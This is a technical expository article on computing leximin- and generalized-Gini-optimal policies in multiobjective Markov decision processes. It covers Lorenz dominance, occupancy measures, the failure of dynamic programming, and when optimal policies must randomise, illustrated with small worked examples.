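# Computing leximin- and OWA-optimal policies in Markov decision processes and multi-agent reinforcement learning

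## Background: decisions that affect several beneficiaries, and rules for ranking the results

In a sequential decision problem, a person or program acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situation in which the next is taken. Many such problems affect several parties at once. The timing of a traffic light determines how long each lane at a junction waits, and a taxi platform's dispatching largely determines what each driver earns. The usual methods maximise the sum of everyone's gains, which can leave one party with almost nothing. An alternative is to track each party's gains separately and rank the results by a rule that gives the most weight to the worst off. Economists have long used such rules to compare distributions of income. Applying them to sequential decisions adds a computational difficulty, because the standard algorithms work on a single number that accumulates step by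 step.

### A decision process with several rewards

The usual model, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each action also yields a reward, which is a single number in an ordinary MDP and a list of numbers, one per beneficiary, when there are several beneficiaries. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) gives the example of a road junction with eight lanes, where each action is a setting of the traffic lights and the aim is to keep each lane's waiting time low.

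In this model, a single decision maker acts and several parties receive rewards. Researchers usually call it a multiobjective MDP, and they call the beneficiaries users, objectives or agents. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, warn against confusing the model with the multiagent MDP, in which several agents act but share one reward.

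A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state, and not on the date or on what happened before. A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, while a stochastic one chooses with fixed probabilities. To compare policies one needs a summary of an endless stream of rewards, and the commonest summary discounts later ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return of beneficiary i under policy π is

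Vᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + … ]

where rᵢ(t) is the reward of beneficiary i in period t and E is the average over all the chance events in the policy and the environment. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten periods away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value. The other common summary is the long-run average reward per period. Either way, a policy ends up with one number per beneficiary, and the list of these numbers is its return vector.

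A very small case is enough to show most of what follows. Suppose a service has a single state, so that nothing it does alters its circumstances, and two actions. "Serve A" pays beneficiaries A, B and C the amounts (6, 0, 1) per period, and "serve B" pays them (0, 4, 1). All that a policy settles is how often the service serves A. Let x be the discounted share of periods that go to A: the first period counts for 1−γ of the whole, the second for (1−γ)γ, and so on, and these shares add up to one. (The number x is the simplest instance of an occupancy measure, a record of how often a policy takes each action in each state.) Multiplying the returns by 1−γ puts them back on the scale of a single period, and the return vector becomes

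(6x, 4−4x, 1).

A policy that serves A with probability x in every period produces this vector. The total is 5+2x, so a decision maker who wants the largest sum always serves A, and B gets nothing.

### Maximin and leximin

One return vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high for every beneficiary and higher for at least one. This comparison requires no view about how returns should be distributed. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy's vector dominates its own. In the example, every policy is Pareto-optimal, because raising x always helps A and hurts B. The same can happen in larger problems. Perny and colleagues give a chain of N+1 states, with two actions in each state but the last, in which the deterministic policies produce 2ᴺ different return vectors for two beneficiaries, all of them Pareto-optimal. Choosing a single policy therefore requires a rule that also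 ranks Pareto-optimal policies against each other.

Maximin, the oldest candidate, selects the policy that maximises min(V₁, …, Vₙ), the return of the worst-off beneficiary. In the example, C always receives 1, so the minimum cannot exceed 1. It equals 1 for every x from 1/6 to 3/4, so maximin ranks all of those policies equally. It also ranks any two vectors with the same minimum equally, even if one is better for everybody else. Nguyen and Weng (2018) describe the "drowning effects" of the minimum in *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems*.

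Leximin fixes this by going on to consider the next-worst-off beneficiary. Let v₍₁₎ ≤ v₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍ₙ₎ be the returns in increasing order. Leximin compares two vectors by sorting each one and finding the first position where they differ; the vector with the larger entry there ranks higher. A leximin-optimal policy can be found by maximising v₍₁₎, then maximising v₍₂₎ among the policies that reach that maximum, and so on up to v₍ₙ₎. In the example, the first stage leaves x between 1/6 and 3/4. Over that range C is worst off, and the second-smallest return is the smaller of 6x and 4−4x. It peaks where the two are equal, at x=0.4, so the leximin optimum is (2.4, 2.4, 1). Leximin sorts each vector separately, so the same position can belong to different beneficiaries in different vectors.

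In *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin works through a similar time-sharing problem. Five people share a room and a radio with five stations. Persons 1 and 2 each like one station that nobody else likes, and each of the other three people likes two of the remaining three stations. The sum-maximising schedule never plays the stations that persons 1 and 2 like. The leximin schedule plays each of those two stations for 2/7 of the day and each of the other three for 1/7, so everybody hears a station they like for 2/7 of the day.

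Leximin allows no compensation between ranks. It places (1, 1, …, 1) above (0, 100, …, 100), a ranking that Weng calls debatable. Moulin points out that no function that gives each vector a single number can reproduce the leximin order. Even with two beneficiaries, such a function would have to score (a, a+1) above (a, a) for every real number a, and (b, b) above (a, a+1) whenever b is larger than a. For each a, the scores of (a, a) and (a, a+1) would then bound an interval, and no two of these intervals would overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so the function cannot exist.

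In return, leximin requires only information about which of any two returns is larger. If all returns are positive, squaring them or taking their logarithms does not change the ranking. Moulin reports that leximin is the only ordering with this invariance that also respects transfers from the better off to the worse off. The rules in the next part lack this invariance, so their users have to consider the scale on which they measure rewards.

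### Ordered weighted averages and the generalized Gini function

An ordered weighted average (OWA) is a weighted sum whose weights attach to ranks:

OWA(v) = w₁·v₍₁₎ + w₂·v₍₂₎ + … + wₙ·v₍ₙ₎.

The weight w₁ goes to whoever is worst off, w₂ to whoever is second worst off, and so on. Yager (1988) introduced the operator in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking* to aggregate criteria in a way that lies between requiring all of them and requiring at least one. Yager numbers the ranks from the largest value down, as Ogryczak and Śliwiński (2002) note in *On solving linear programs with the ordered weighted averaging objective*, so readers comparing formulas from the two traditions need to check the order of the weights. Weights (1, 0, …, 0) give the minimum, equal weights give the average, and weights (0, …, 0, 1) give the maximum, so not every choice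 of weights is fair.

The generalized Gini function (GGF) is an OWA whose weights decrease from the worst-off beneficiary to the best-off. The family goes back to Weymark's *Generalized Gini inequality indices* (1981), a paper on measuring income inequality. The name comes from one choice of weights, which Nguyen and Weng give as wᵢ = (2(n−i)+1)/n², or (5/9, 3/9, 1/9) for three beneficiaries. With these weights, the score equals the average return multiplied by one minus the ordinary Gini index, which is zero under perfect equality. At x=0.4 in the example, the average is 1.93, the Gini index is 0.16 and the score is 1.62. Minimising the Gini index alone would select (1, 1, 1), whose index is zero, over (2.4, 2.4, 1), even though the second gives two beneficiaries more and the third no less. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, explain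 that minimising the index need not give a Pareto-optimal result, because the index divides by the total.

Definitions of the family differ in which weights they allow. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) requires the weights to be positive and strictly decreasing. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) allows equal and zero weights, which makes maximin a member of the family. Under the stricter definition, maximin and the plain average are only limiting cases. The guarantees below hold in full only when the weights are positive and strictly decreasing.

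Leximin is also a limit of the GGF. Ogryczak and Śliwiński describe it as the case in which the differences between the weights tend to infinity, while Siddique and colleagues let the ratio of each weight to the next tend to infinity. The ratio condition is safer, because multiplying all the weights by a million widens every difference without changing any ranking. For any fixed weights, the GGF and leximin disagree on some vectors. With two beneficiaries and weights in the ratio r to 1, the GGF ranks (0, K) above (1, 1) whenever K exceeds r + 1, whereas leximin always ranks (1, 1) higher.

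### A minimum over permutations

Sorting looks like an obstacle to optimisation, since it is not a linear operation. For falling weights there is a way to write the GGF without it. Take all the ways of assigning the n weights to the n beneficiaries, compute the ordinary weighted sum for each, and keep the smallest:

GGF(v) = min over permutations σ of ( w_σ(1)·v₁ + w_σ(2)·v₂ + … + w_σ(n)·vₙ ).

An exchange argument shows that this is the same function. Suppose an assignment gives a larger weight to a better-off beneficiary than to a worse-off one. Swapping the two weights lowers the sum by the difference in weights times the difference in returns. No swap can lower the smallest sum, so its assignment pairs the largest weight with the smallest return, the second largest weight with the second smallest return, and so on. With weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) and returns (6, 0, 1), the six assignments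 give sums from 8/7 to 26/7, and the GGF is 8/7.

For a fixed permutation, the sum is a linear function of the returns. The GGF is the minimum of finitely many such functions, so it is concave and piecewise linear. It is linear as long as the order of the beneficiaries' returns stays the same, and its slope changes where two returns are equal. Concavity means that the score of a mixture is at least the corresponding weighted average of the scores of its parts. Under the same weights, always serving A scores 8/7 and always serving B scores 6/7, but dividing the time equally gives returns of (3, 2, 1) and a score of 11/7.

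An OWA loses this property if its weights increase anywhere along the ranks. The maximum, for example, never scores a mixture above the better of its two components. Linear programming can handle the GGF mainly because the GGF is concave, but writing out every permutation is impractical beyond a few beneficiaries, since ten beneficiaries have 3,628,800 permutations.

### Lorenz vectors

A second way of writing the GGF uses running totals. The Lorenz vector of v has the components

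Lₖ(v) = v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎ + … + v₍ₖ₎,

that is, the smallest return, the sum of the two smallest, and so on up to the grand total. Each sorted return is the difference between two neighbouring components, v₍ₖ₎ = Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁ (with L₀ = 0). Substituting this into the OWA formula and collecting terms gives

OWA(v) = (w₁−w₂)·L₁ + (w₂−w₃)·L₂ + … + (wₙ₋₁−wₙ)·Lₙ₋₁ + wₙ·Lₙ.

The identity holds for any OWA. If the weights are nonincreasing, none of the coefficients is negative, and if the weights are also positive and strictly decreasing, all of the coefficients are positive. The GGF is then an ordinary weighted sum of Lorenz components instead of returns.

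One vector Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. In the example, always serving B gives the Lorenz vector (0, 1, 5), and x=0.4 gives (1, 3.4, 5.8), which is higher in every component. x=0.4 Lorenz-dominates every smaller x, so the Lorenz test eliminates two fifths of the range, none of which the Pareto test could eliminate. No mix from 0.4 to 1 Lorenz-dominates another.

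How many Pareto-optimal vectors Lorenz dominance discards depends on the problem. In the chain that Perny and colleagues describe, the two returns always add up to 2ᴺ−1, and of the 2ᴺ Pareto-optimal vectors only the two most equal ones are Lorenz-optimal. With N=3 those are (3, 4) and (4, 3). They also alter the chain so that each unit gained by the poorer beneficiary takes two units from the richer one, and the number of Lorenz-optimal vectors is then exponential again. Lorenz dominance cannot rank two vectors when one gives the poorer beneficiary more but has a smaller total, whereas a GGF uses its weights to rank them.

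### Efficiency, impartiality and transfers

Siddique and colleagues claim that the GGF has three properties. Efficiency means that a vector that Pareto-dominates another always scores higher. Impartiality means that exchanging the returns of two beneficiaries leaves the score unchanged. Equity, which economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle, means that a transfer from a better-off beneficiary to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as it is smaller than the gap between them.

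The weights must all be positive to guarantee efficiency. If some returns rise and none falls, then none of the sorted returns falls, and at least one rises because the total has risen. With positive weights, the weighted sum therefore rises too. Maximin does not guarantee efficiency because it gives zero weight to every return except the smallest, so its value can stay the same when other returns rise.

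OWA is impartial for any choice of weights. It sorts the returns before weighting them, so the result doesn't depend on which beneficiary receives which return.

Equity requires strictly decreasing weights, and the Lorenz identity gives the quickest proof that they suffice. The component Lₖ is the smallest total held by any k beneficiaries. Suppose i is better off than j and gives j an amount ε smaller than the gap between them. A group of k that contains both or neither keeps the same total, and a group that contains only j gains. A group that contains only i loses ε, but i still has more than j had before the transfer, so the group's total is still larger than the original total of the same group with j in place of i. Every group of k therefore holds at least the old Lₖ, so no Lorenz component falls. At least one rises, because the components determine the sorted returns, which the transfer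 changes. With strictly decreasing weights, every coefficient in the identity is positive, so the score rises.

For example, moving one unit from A to B turns (4.5, 1, 1) into (3.5, 2, 1). Under the weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) the score rises by 2/7 − 1/7 = 1/7, the difference between the weights of the two ranks.

Perny and colleagues also recall the converse, that whenever one vector Lorenz-dominates another, a sequence of such transfers and Pareto improvements leads from the dominated vector to the dominating one. For example, moving one unit from the first component of (12, 9) to the second gives (11, 10), and adding one unit to the second component then gives (11, 11).

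### Scoring three mixes

When the service in the example shifts time from A to B, A loses six units for every four that B gains, so one-for-one transfers are not possible. Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on the weights. The table compares the sum-maximising mix, the leximin optimum and a mix in between under two sets of weights, a steep one (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) and a flat one (0.40, 0.35, 0.25).

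| x | Return vector (A, B, C) | Total | Lorenz vector | Steep score | Flat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 0, 1) | 7 | (0, 1, 7) | 1.14 | 1.85 |
| 0.75 | (4.5, 1, 1) | 6.5 | (1, 2, 6.5) | 1.5 | 1.875 |
| 0.4 | (2.4, 2.4, 1) | 5.8 | (1, 3.4, 5.8) | 1.6 | 1.84 |

The steep weights select x=0.4 and the flat ones x=0.75, and these mixes are the best over all values of x, not only the three in the table. The score is piecewise linear in x and bends at 1/6, 0.4 and 0.75, where two beneficiaries are equally well off, so checking the slopes is enough. Between 0.4 and 0.75, C is worst off, B is next and A is best off, and the score changes at the rate 6w₃ − 4w₂. Giving A more time therefore raises the score only if w₂ is less than 1.5 times w₃. The ratio w₂/w₃ is 2 for the steep weights and 1.4 for the flat ones, so the score falls with the steep weights and rises with the flat ones. Above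 0.75, B is worst off and the rate becomes 6w₃ − 4w₁. This rate is negative for the flat weights, whose w₁ is 1.6 times w₃, so the score is highest at x=0.75. With slightly flatter weights, it would be highest at x=1.

Two features of this example carry over to larger problems. First, the GGF reaches the leximin optimum with moderate weights, at a ratio just above 1.5, even though no weights reproduce the leximin order on all vectors. Second, as the weights flatten, the optimum jumps from x=0.4 to x=0.75, and the values in between are optimal only at a ratio of exactly 1.5, where they all tie. Do and Usunier prove for randomised rankings in recommender systems, where the set of options is convex, that every Lorenz-efficient solution maximises a GGF for some admissible weights. Such a solution may only tie for the maximum, as x=0.5 does here.

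All of these scores apply the rule to expected returns. One could also apply it to the actual returns from each run and average the scores, which can give a very different result. Suppose the service draws lots once, at the start, and then serves A for ever with probability 0.4 and B for ever otherwise. The expected return vector is still (2.4, 2.4, 1), with a steep score of 1.6. But every run leaves either A or B with nothing, and the realised scores average 0.97. Because the GGF is concave, this average can never exceed the score of the expected returns. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one must optimise the welfare of expected returns to guarantee fair treatment, because the welfare function is non-linear. Non-linearity explains why the two objectives differ, but not which one is fair, and someone who experiences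 only one run may well prefer to optimise the average of the realised scores.

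## The set of achievable returns, and why step-by-step optimisation fails

With a single reward, nobody has to compare whole policies, because the problem splits into one small decision per state. Let V(s) be the largest expected return obtainable from state s onward. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ·Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a)·V(s′) ]

where p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Dynamic programming starts from any guess at V, applies the right-hand side again and again until the numbers settle, and then selects the maximising action in each state. For this to work, the best continuation from a state must not depend on how the process reached that state. With one reward it doesn't. Whatever the planner has already collected adds the same constant to the value of every continuation, and adding a constant to two numbers never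 changes which is larger. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, call this the time consistency property. It makes one policy optimal from every state at once, so that, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out, the policy stays optimal whatever the distribution over starting states.

### A ranking that reverses along the way

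This property no longer holds when the returns are sorted. For example, suppose a process with two beneficiaries, A and B, starts in state s₁, where the only action gives them rewards of (4, 0) and leads to s₂. In s₂ the planner chooses between an action that gives (0, 4) and one that gives (3, 3), and then the process ends. We ignore discounting for now.

Leximin ranks (3, 3) above (0, 4) when only the rewards from s₂ onward count, because the worst-off beneficiary gets 3 instead of 0. Including the earlier reward of (4, 0) from s₁ makes the totals (7, 3) and (4, 4), and leximin then ranks (4, 4) higher because B, who got nothing earlier, ends with 4 instead of 3. A dynamic program works backward from the end, so it would choose (3, 3) in s₂ and end with (7, 3).

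Neither randomising nor discounting removes the conflict. If the planner takes the (0, 4) action with probability p, the expected totals are (7−3p, 3+p) from s₁, which is best at p=1, and (3−3p, 3+p) from s₂, which is best at p=0. With a discount factor γ, the worst-off beneficiary's total from s₁ is 4γ under the (0, 4) action and 3γ under the (3, 3) action, so the ranking stays the same. For a GGF, the conflict arises only if w₁ is more than three times w₂, because every GGF favours (3, 3) from s₂ but favours (4, 4) from s₁ only under that condition.

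An optimal policy can therefore depend on where the process starts. A planner who intended to take the (0, 4) action may also want to switch to (3, 3) after reaching s₂, if they consider only future rewards. Decision theorists call this change of plan dynamic inconsistency.

Ogryczak, Perny and Weng (2011), in *On Minimizing Ordered Weighted Regrets in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the Bellman principle fails for a close relative of the OWA of returns. They defined each beneficiary's regret as the gap between the best expected return that any policy could give that beneficiary and the return achieved, and they minimised an OWA of the regrets. The optimal policy then depends on the starting state. Their *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) found the same for a weighted variant of OWA applied to shortfalls from a reference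 point. Siddique and colleagues adapted an example from the 2013 paper to the GGF, with three states and weights of (5/9, 4/9). Although the ratio of the weights is only 1.25, the best action in the second state changes with the starting state. From the first state, the best plan takes the action "Up" in both the first and the second state, but a planner who starts in the second state does better with "Down".

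Counting what each beneficiary has already received fixes the problem in the two-step example, where nothing is random, but it can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose s₁ gives rewards of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. A planner that responds to the actual reward takes the (0, 4) action after (4, 0), for a total of (4, 4), and the (3, 3) action after (0, 4), for a total of (3, 7). The expected totals are (3.5, 5.5). Taking the (3, 3) action in both cases gives (5, 5), which leximin ranks higher. When welfare is computed from expected returns, the right action in s₂ depends on the whole plan, including the branches that did not occur.

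Dynamic programming fails here because it keeps one continuation per state and discards the others. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* that a Bellman recursion still holds if one keeps them all. The achievable set then consists of functions, each giving one policy's expected cost vector from every starting state. Combining every choice of current action probabilities with every function in the set as a continuation gives back the same set. Unlike the ordinary Bellman equation, this one has more than one solution, including the empty set, and the achievable set is the largest.

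The functions cannot be split into their values at each state and recombined. Consider an example with two states and two actions, where the actions have cost vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and neither affects the transitions. One policy achieves (1/(1−γ), 0) from the first state and another achieves (0, 1/(1−γ)) from the second, but no single policy that depends only on the time step and current state achieves both. Runs from the two starting states can later be in the same state at the same time, and the policy must then choose actions the same way in both.

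Tracking whole sets is also computationally demanding. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) note in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the number of candidate policies an early dynamic-programming method for several objectives must keep grows exponentially with the time horizon.

### Occupancy measures

There is a more compact description of the same set, which counts visits instead of listing vectors. The occupancy measure of a policy gives, for each state s and action a, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a in s:

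x(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the state in period t is s and the action is a).

Beneficiary i's expected reward in period t is the sum, over all pairs of states and actions, of the probability of the pair times rᵢ(s,a). Discounting these amounts and adding them up over all periods gives

Vᵢ = Σₛ Σₐ rᵢ(s,a)·x(s,a).

Returns are therefore linear in x, but generally not in the policy's action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a state is a product of several earlier probabilities.

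Not every table of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure, since visits to a state have to come from somewhere. Perny and colleagues impose one equation per state, which in slightly rearranged form is

Σₐ x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ·Σₛ′ Σₐ′ p(s|s′,a′)·x(s′,a′), with x(s,a) ≥ 0.

These are the flow constraints. The left side is the discounted number of visits to s, whatever action follows. On the right, μ(s) is the probability that the process starts in s, and the double sum counts arrivals from the previous period. Each time the policy takes a′ in s′, the process moves to s with probability p(s|s′,a′), and the factor γ discounts the arrival because it comes one period later. Adding up the equations for all states gives a total of 1/(1−γ) discounted visits, or 10 if γ is 0.9. The service example has only one state, so its two entries only have to add up to 1/(1−γ), and multiplying them by 1−γ gives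 the shares x and 1−x.

In the two-step example, the constraints (with γ=1, since the process ends) require one visit to s₁ and one to s₂. If q is the fraction of the visit to s₂ that uses the (0, 4) action, the returns are (7−3q, 3+q). Starting in s₂ instead removes the visit to s₁ and shifts every achievable vector by (−4, 0), to (3−3q, 3+q). Such a shift never changes which vector maximises a fixed weighted sum, but can change which is best after sorting.

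To get from a measure back to a policy, divide the entries for each state by their total:

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σₐ′ x(s,a′).

If a state has no visits, any action will do there. To check that this policy really produces x, write y(s) for the total visits to s. The flow constraints become

y(s) = μ(s) + γ·Σₛ′ P(s|s′)·y(s′)

where P(s|s′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s under the new policy. The policy's own visit counts satisfy these equations too, and there is only one solution. If there were two, their difference would equal γ times a redistributed copy of itself. Redistributing cannot increase the total of the absolute values, so the difference must be zero.

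### Why stationary policies are enough

The expected visits under any policy satisfy the flow constraints, even if the policy depends on the date, the rewards so far or a coin tossed at the start, because the next state still depends only on the current state and action. Dividing these visits as above gives a stationary stochastic policy with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected return for every beneficiary.

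Suppose the service alternates between A and B, starting with A, and γ is 0.9. A's discounted share is (1−γ)·(1+γ²+γ⁴+…) = 1/(1+γ), or about 0.526. A policy that serves A with that probability in every period has the same return vector, about (3.16, 1.89, 1).

This is the core of Lemma 3.1 in Siddique and colleagues' paper, which states that there is always a stationary stochastic policy that is optimal for the GGF. For discounted rewards, they adapt a theorem from Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). A policy's GGF score depends only on its occupancy measure, so replacing the policy with a stationary one that has the same occupancy measure leaves the score unchanged. The argument doesn't use the GGF's formula, so it also applies to leximin.

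It does require that the score depend on expected returns alone. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, illustrate this limit with a single state where one action loops and the other ends the process. A policy that loops exactly n times and then stops has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure, but the original's runs all have the same length while the counterpart's vary randomly. The two policies therefore have the same welfare of expected returns but may differ in the expected welfare of realised returns.

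Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) claim in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that policies which take accrued rewards into account are fairer than stationary ones. The lemma also limits this claim. If the score is the discounted welfare of expected returns, such policies can beat deterministic stationary policies but not the best stochastic stationary policy.

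Stationary random policies are sufficient on the condition, stated in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019), that the beneficiaries share a discount factor. Suppose A discounts at 0.5 and B at 0.9, and being served for a period is worth 6 to A and 4 to B. If the service serves A in the first period and B in every later one, A's return on the per-period scale is 3, since the first period has half of A's total weight. B's return is 3.6, since the later periods have nine tenths of B's total weight. A stationary policy that gives A a return of 3 must serve A half the time, which leaves B with a return of 2.

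The number of states matters less. Siddique and colleagues prove their results for finite problems and conjecture similar results for continuous spaces. For discounted rewards, *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) had already extended the equivalence of occupancy measures to a very general class of state spaces, including continuous ones.

### The polytope of return vectors

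The flow constraints are a finite list of linear equations and inequalities, and they fix the total number of visits. Their solutions therefore form a convex polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. A linear map turns a polytope into a polytope, so the achievable return vectors also form one. In the service example, this set is the line segment from (0, 4, 1) to (6, 0, 1).

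Convexity means that any weighted average of two achievable return vectors is also achievable. A policy that achieves it can be found by averaging the two policies' occupancy measures, not their action probabilities. For example, in a two-state process, "stop" in the first state ends the process and "go" leads to the second state, where "go" gives a reward of 1 and "stop" gives nothing. Always going returns 1 and always stopping returns 0. Tossing a coin in each state returns only 0.25 on average, since both tosses have to come up "go". Averaging the two occupancy measures and normalising gives a policy that tosses a coin in the first state and always goes in the second, because only the always-go policy reaches the second state. This policy returns 0.5 on average, which is the mean of the two original returns.

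Deterministic stationary policies produce all the corners. Each corner is the unique maximum of some fixed weighted sum of the returns, and maximising such a sum is an ordinary single-reward problem, which always has a deterministic stationary solution. Li and colleagues prove this assuming that the process can start in any state. They also show that neighbouring corners on the Pareto-optimal part of the boundary almost always come from policies that differ in a single state. A nonlinear score may reach its maximum between the corners, as *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) observes for average costs. The leximin optimum of the service example, (2.4, 2.4, 1), lies inside the segment, so no deterministic stationary policy achieves it.

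Listing the corners is infeasible in all but small problems. With 100 states and 5 actions per state, there are 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic stationary policies, or roughly 10⁷⁰. The flow constraints describe the same polytope with 100 equations in 500 variables, and an algorithm can optimise a welfare function directly over those variables.

### Long-run averages

If the planner cares about the average reward per period, a one-off payment of (4, 0) on the way to a state has no effect, since an endless number of periods dilutes it to nothing. The flow constraints change accordingly. Let q(s,a) be the long-run share of periods in which the policy takes a in s. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, give the constraints as

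Σₐ q(s,a) = Σₛ′ Σₐ′ p(s|s′,a′)·q(s′,a′), with Σₛ Σₐ q(s,a) = 1 and q(s,a) ≥ 0.

The starting distribution no longer appears, but it could still matter if the process could not get from one region to another. Siddique and colleagues therefore assume that the process is weakly communicating, which means that every state can be reached from every other under some policy, apart from any states that every stationary policy eventually leaves for good.

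They state in their Lemma 3.3 that some GGF-optimal policy then has the same average return vector from every starting state. Suppose an optimal policy scored higher from s₁ than from s₂. One could keep its choices in the states it keeps visiting after starting in s₁, and everywhere else follow a policy that leads to those states. The process would end up in them from any start, so s₂ would give the same return as s₁. A planner with such a policy has no reason to revise it midway. But judging each action on its own still fails. In the service example, leximin ranks (6, 0, 1) above (0, 4, 1), so a planner who compared only the immediate payments would always serve A.

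Both lemmas are slightly too strong for the average-reward case, because stationary policies may approach the optimum without reaching it. Suppose staying at location 1 pays (1, 0), staying at location 2 pays (0, 1), moving between them pays nothing, and the process starts at location 1. The best average is (0.5, 0.5). A planner can achieve it by alternating between the locations and staying longer each time, so that the share of periods spent moving shrinks to zero. A stationary policy that moves with probability ε > 0 from either location gets (1−ε)/2 for each beneficiary. If ε = 0, it never leaves location 1 and gets (1, 0). In *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes*, Cheung (2019) applies the objective to the average rewards realised in a run, and uses a larger example of this kind to prove that every stationary policy can fall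 short of the optimum by an amount that does not vanish with time.

The proof of Lemma 3.1 misses this case because it extends a result about single rewards. For one reward, some stationary policy does at least as well as any given policy at all discount factors close to 1. With several rewards, the matching stationary policy can change with the discount factor. For example, a planner who tosses a coin at the start, then either stays at location 1 for ever or moves once and stays at location 2, has an expected average of (0.5, 0.5). The matching stationary policy for discount factor γ leaves location 1 with probability (1−γ)/(2−γ) per period. This probability falls to zero as γ approaches 1, so the limiting policy never leaves. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) similarly randomises once at the start to attain the optimum of a constrained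 average-cost problem.

Yu and colleagues show that in a weakly communicating process, the measures of stationary policies include every corner of the polytope and its whole interior, and lack at most some other points on the boundary. Stationary policies therefore come arbitrarily close to the optimum for any continuous score, such as the GGF. If each stationary policy settles into a single set of recurring states, wherever it starts, the measures cover the whole polytope and some stationary policy attains the optimum.

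## When an optimal policy must randomise or use history

In the recurring example, any x between 1/6 and 3/4 guarantees everyone at least 1, while always taking the same action leaves someone with 0. Those are the only two deterministic stationary policies, so the service must mix the actions to do better. The same is true with n beneficiaries and n actions that each give 1 to a different beneficiary. Every deterministic stationary policy guarantees 0, while choosing among the actions with equal probability guarantees 1/n.

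A fixed weighted sum of returns never creates such a gap, because one end of the segment between two return vectors is always at least as good as every point in between. A concave score can be higher between the ends than at either end. The GGF is the smallest of several weighted sums, and moving towards one corner of the polytope raises some of these sums and lowers others, so the smallest can peak between the corners, as it does at x=0.4 with the steep weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7).

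This matters for methods that first compute a convex coverage set, which lists a best policy for each weighted sum, and then pick the fairest policy on the list. Siddique and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on learning sets of fair policies, state that a convex coverage set always contains a GGF-optimal policy. That is true if the set includes mixtures that tie for best. In the example, every mix ties when A's weight is two thirds of B's. But a set with only "always A" and "always B" also covers every weighted sum, and it contains no GGF-optimal policy. Their proof takes a best policy for each permutation of the weights separately, but different permutations can have different best policies.

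### How much randomising is enough

A planner never needs to mix more than n deterministic policies for n beneficiaries. Optima for leximin, or for a GGF with positive weights, lie on the boundary of the polytope, since from an interior point the planner could raise every return. A boundary point lies on a face with at most n−1 dimensions. If a mixture uses more than n corners of that face, the planner can shift probability among them without moving the point until one corner's probability reaches zero, and can repeat this until n corners remain. The example with n actions shows that the bound is tight, because omitting any action leaves some beneficiary with nothing.

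The planner can draw one of the n policies at the start, or average their occupancy measures to get a stationary policy. The stationary policy needs to randomise in only a few states. Zhang and Shah (2015), in *On Fairness in Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, compute a maximin policy with a linear program that maximises a number z subject to the flow constraints and to z ≤ Vᵢ for each beneficiary i. If a linear program has an optimum, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints. This program has one flow constraint per state and one further constraint per beneficiary, and z is one of the positive variables. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one action, which leaves at most n−1 positive variables for extra actions. With 100 states and three beneficiaries, some maximin policy therefore randomises in at most two states.

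### Policies that may not randomise

Zhang and Shah see no reason to exclude stochastic policies in most applications, but they add that flipping a coin may be inappropriate when a policy decides which patients get critical medical equipment. A planner who accepts this objection has to search among deterministic policies.

If the policy must also be stationary, the planner can add constraints to the linear program. Perny and colleagues use a set that they take from Dolgov and Durfee, with a new variable d(s,a) for each state and action that must equal 0 or 1:

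Σₐ d(s,a) ≤ 1 and (1−γ)·x(s,a) ≤ d(s,a).

The left-hand constraint lets the planner switch on at most one action per state, and the right-hand one forces x(s,a) to zero for every action that is off. The right-hand constraint doesn't restrict actions that are on, because all the discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ).

The result is a mixed-integer linear program. Solvers usually start by letting the 0–1 variables take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the optimum. The bound is weak here because setting d(s,a) = (1−γ)·x(s,a) satisfies both constraints for every stochastic policy, so the relaxed program is equivalent to the original one. In the service example, it gives a maximin value of 1, although the best deterministic stationary policy achieves 0. The solver must close this gap by fixing variables at 0 or 1 and comparing the cases.

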